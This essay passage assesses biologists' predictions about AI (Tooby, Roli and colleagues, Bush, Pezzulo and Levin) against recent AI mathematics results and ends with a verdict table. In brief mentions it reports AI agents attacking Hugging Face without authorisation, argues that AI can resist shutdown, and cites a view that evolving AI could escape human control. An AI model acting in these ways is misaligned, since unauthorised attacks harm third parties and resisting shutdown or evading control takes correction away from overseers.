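Tooby also observed that the AI systems of 2015 had only trivial motives and few ways to act, and wrote that it would be "insane" to give them desires and the power to act on them. His description was accurate, but he based it on observing the machines, not on biology. Developers have since built agents that can act, whether or not they desire anything. His claim that the foreseeable danger came from people and not from AI is harder to maintain now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face without authorisation.

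A reader in 2015 had good reason to take Tooby seriously on specialised mental programs, though psychologists disagreed about how much of the mind consists of them. Tooby had no comparable evidence that the trade-off would prevent a computer from becoming generally intelligent.

### New uses for an engine block

An engine block can drive a car, but people can also use it as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue from such examples that AI cannot reach general intelligence as long as it runs on algorithms:

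1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
2. An algorithm can only deduce, and only within categories that its designers have fixed, openly or by implication.
3. An algorithm therefore cannot discover a truly new use, as crows and chimpanzees do when they improvise tools.

They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. By moving at random, it may find out that the block is hard and sharp. But it cannot know that this matters and that pushing the block to the left does not, so it gets no sign of progress until a coconut breaks. They conclude that it could succeed only by luck, unless someone had programmed the answer in.

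Biologists are good judges of what crows and chimpanzees can do, but the bridge premise, step 2, is about computers, and the conclusion does not follow from it. Nobody can list every English sentence in advance either, yet a program can print any of them with 26 letters and some punctuation marks. Roli and colleagues compare a program's world to Lego bricks, which fit together only in fixed ways, and contrast it with one where people also have sticky tape and a cutter. But a fixed alphabet is enough to describe the tape, the cutter and anything anyone might do with them. The hard part is finding the few useful descriptions among the useless ones, and only experiments can show how well a program does that.

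The coconut problem is no longer a fair test, because a model's training text may include the paper, which gives the answer. Mathematics offers a better test. Roli and colleagues cite Andrew Wiles, who compared his search for a proof of Fermat's last theorem to stumbling around dark rooms until he found each light switch. They accept that a finished proof is a deduction, but hold that the insight leading to it is "not algorithmic".

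The unit-distance proof is strong evidence against this. Mathematicians had believed for nearly 80 years that grids like Erdős's were about the best possible. The model built a better arrangement, which Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes as a more elaborate grid in a kind of higher dimension, with symmetries that put more pairs of points one unit apart. The number theorist Arul Shankar concluded that such models can have "original ingenious ideas".

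Other recent results are weaker evidence about insight, for different reasons:

- In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. A long search can sometimes turn up a counterexample without much insight.
- In September an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, so it is less clear how much of the idea was the model's own.
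- In November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also separates getting a result from understanding it. Its 17 million lines are written in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers within a day. But *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) notes that it has no version people can read. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone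 who thinks that machines produce results without understanding them could accept the proof and still hold that view.

Roli and colleagues anticipated surprising results, and they reply that a program's output always follows from its rules and data, however creative it looks. That is true of everything a program could produce, so no achievement could count against their argument. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also used mathematics that others had developed. If combining existing ideas does not count as insight when a machine does it, many famous human discoveries would not count either.

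They also compare their argument to Kurt Gödel's proof that no consistent set of rules can capture all the truths of arithmetic. But they concede that the truths left out seldom matter in practice, and that algorithms may model most of what a living system does. If the comparison holds, a machine could fall short of an organism in principle and still do nearly everything people want from it.

Roli and colleagues' best evidence from computers comes from artificial life. Digital organisms in simulations such as Tierra tend to stop becoming more complex after a while. Roli and colleagues attribute this to the simulations' fixed worlds, where an organism can eat only what the programmers made edible. They may be right about these simulations, though small computers and simple surroundings might also explain the result. An AI agent that uses the internet is not confined to a fixed world of this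 kind.

None of the mathematical results counts against the biologists' claim that machines do not set their own goals. OpenAI chose the Erdős problem for its model, and Alpöge had been interested in the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that only things that manufacture themselves can have goals of their own. By that definition a program has no goals of its own, whatever it does, so experiments cannot refute the claim. The claim also offers little reassurance, because a system can resist being switched off to pursue a goal that someone gave it. Roli and colleagues nevertheless call fears of general AI greatly exaggerated because "no machine will want anything".

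### Two states run by AI

In *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* (Scientific American, November 2023), the biologist Eliot Bush draws several lessons from the history of life. His premise is that machines able to act independently and upgrade their own designs would obey the same evolutionary laws as bacteria, animals and plants.

A single machine that keeps rewriting itself does not meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and even the varied descendants of the Darwin Gödel Machine were under a breeder's control. Bush can apply the laws of evolution only if there is also copying, inheritance and competition outside human control.

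He does describe competition, using an example in which AI runs two countries whose people no longer contribute much to the economy. One country devotes itself to its people's pleasures. The other spends less on people and more on resources and technology, so it becomes more powerful, and it might take over the first and eventually dispense with its own people. If the two start equal and grow by 2% and 4% a year, the second will be about 2.6 times as large after 50 years. But this is a compound interest calculation that uses no biology. Whether the larger country would attack depends on its goals, weapons and treaties, and a biologist has no special authority on those.

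Bush also expects AI to advance in steps and to merge with things that already exist, such as companies with human owners and machine-run operations. He compares this to the evolution of large organisms, which had to wait until cells could stick together and communicate. AI has entered existing businesses much as he expected, probably because they already have customers and money, and a Claude model has run a vending business. But engineers, unlike evolution, can replace a whole design at once, and even small steps can follow one another quickly. AI models reached silver-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and gold-medal scores in 2025.

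Like Tooby, Bush sees people as a source of danger, because they would bring a desire to dominate into any partnership with machines. He finds some hope in bacteria, which survived the arrival of animals and plants. People might keep a niche too, since they need oxygen and food and machines do not. But these separate needs do not reduce competition for the energy, land and metals that people and machines both need.

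Bush's last lesson is that early events matter. Many of the animals that appeared in the Cambrian explosion, more than 500 million years ago, left no descendants, and the survivors founded the major groups alive today. If AI develops in a similar way, people have the most influence now. That condition matters because Bush acknowledges that even computer scientists do not know how AI will progress over ten years. He deserves deference on the Cambrian and on bacteria, but his forecasts depend mostly on economics and politics, and many concern events that have not happened yet.

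### Tadpoles with eyes on their tails

When researchers gave tadpoles eyes on their tails, the eyes grew nerves to the spinal cord instead of the brain, and the tadpoles could still learn from what they saw. In newts, eight to ten cells normally surround the hollow centre of a kidney tubule. When researchers made the cells larger by adding extra copies of the genome, fewer cells formed the same tube, and when the cells were very large, a single cell bent around itself to form it.

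The cognitive scientist Giovanni Pezzulo and the biologist Michael Levin regard both as examples of intelligence. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), they use a definition attributed to the psychologist William James, that intelligence means reaching a fixed goal by variable means. They call this flexibility, and add scalability, the capacity to take on new kinds of problem and pursue new goals. They consider flexibility and scalability "largely unparalleled in current AI systems".

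They attribute these abilities to five features of living things. Organisms are autonomous, are made of active parts, constantly rebuild themselves, use physical constraints, and coordinate their parts through signals at every level. The bridge premise is that building these features into machines would make them more flexible too.

The OpenAI model was flexible by James's definition, because it had a fixed goal, to settle Erdős's conjecture, and reached it by means that surprised the experts. The verdict that AI cannot match living flexibility was therefore out of date within months as a claim about solving problems in general. The proof does not affect the claim about bodies, since no language model repairs the chips it runs on or makes new ones. It also does not show that a model can keep learning without losing what it knew. The language models that lost their English when they switched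 to German or Finnish are evidence that this problem is real.

In a revised version of the paper, Pezzulo and Levin make a narrower claim, which fits the evidence better than the broad verdict. They accept that generative AI may be very flexible at tasks that people have set up, and that methods such as self-play, in which a system learns by competing against itself, are "rapidly changing" how far AI depends on people. But they say that designers usually still supply the network's architecture and its measure of error, and that robots that assemble themselves from modules still need someone to make the parts.

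Living things have to rebuild themselves because their parts age and die, but machines may not need to. In a data centre, a technician can replace a faulty chip and reload the weights, so unreliable parts don't constrain an AI system in the same way. They could constrain a robot on a distant planet. Pezzulo and Levin consider this kind of objection and reply that constraints are "a source of strength" for organisms. The simulated cheetah that ran better after its network had passed through a genomic bottleneck gives them some support. But they do not report an experiment comparing the same AI system with and without one of their five features.

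Copying these features could also bring new dangers. A cell that stops responding to signals from the rest of the body may pursue its own survival and reproduction, which is how they explain cancer. They think robots are safe from this for now because engineers give their parts very little autonomy, but they recommend building machines from autonomous parts.

Biologists' findings about the tadpoles and newts deserve trust, but tests of AI systems count for more than biologists' opinions on whether AI is equally flexible. Pezzulo and Levin propose some good tests. They would study machines as biologists study animals, by changing the conditions, disturbing the system and analysing how it fails. They would also grade flexibility, scalability and autonomy separately, so a model could score highly for mathematics without getting credit for choosing its own problems.

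### Six verdicts compared

The table adds Zador and LeCun's verdict on survival and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's on evolvable AI, and applies the rule of partial deference. A few selected cases can't show how often biologists are right about AI, especially since most of these verdicts are bold and several contain some claims that have fared better than others.

| Verdict | Defer to biologists on | How the claims about AI stand in late 2026 |
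|---|---|---|
| Tooby: no master algorithm for general intelligence | Evolved mental programs, with some caution | **Wrong** about general methods; **right for reasons within biology** that engineered systems would find relationships people had missed |
| Roli and colleagues: algorithms cannot find truly new uses or want anything | How animals improvise | **Wrong** about mathematical insight; **not yet testable** on wanting, which they define in terms of life |
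| Bush: AI will merge with existing institutions, and competition may threaten people | The history of life | **Right for other reasons** about merging; **not yet testable** on the threat |
| Pezzulo and Levin: AI largely lacks the flexibility of living things | How bodies adapt and repair themselves | **Right for reasons within biology** about self-repair; **wrong** about solving problems in general |
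| Zador and LeCun: AI will not try to survive, because it did not evolve | Where animals' survival instinct comes from | **Right for reasons within biology** that AI inherits no such instinct; **wrong** that this rules out resisting shutdown |
| Müller, Steels and Szathmáry: evolving AI could escape human control | What selection does to anything that copies itself with inherited differences | **Right for reasons within biology** that incomplete control favours evasion; **not yet testable** on how soon AI will evolve freely |
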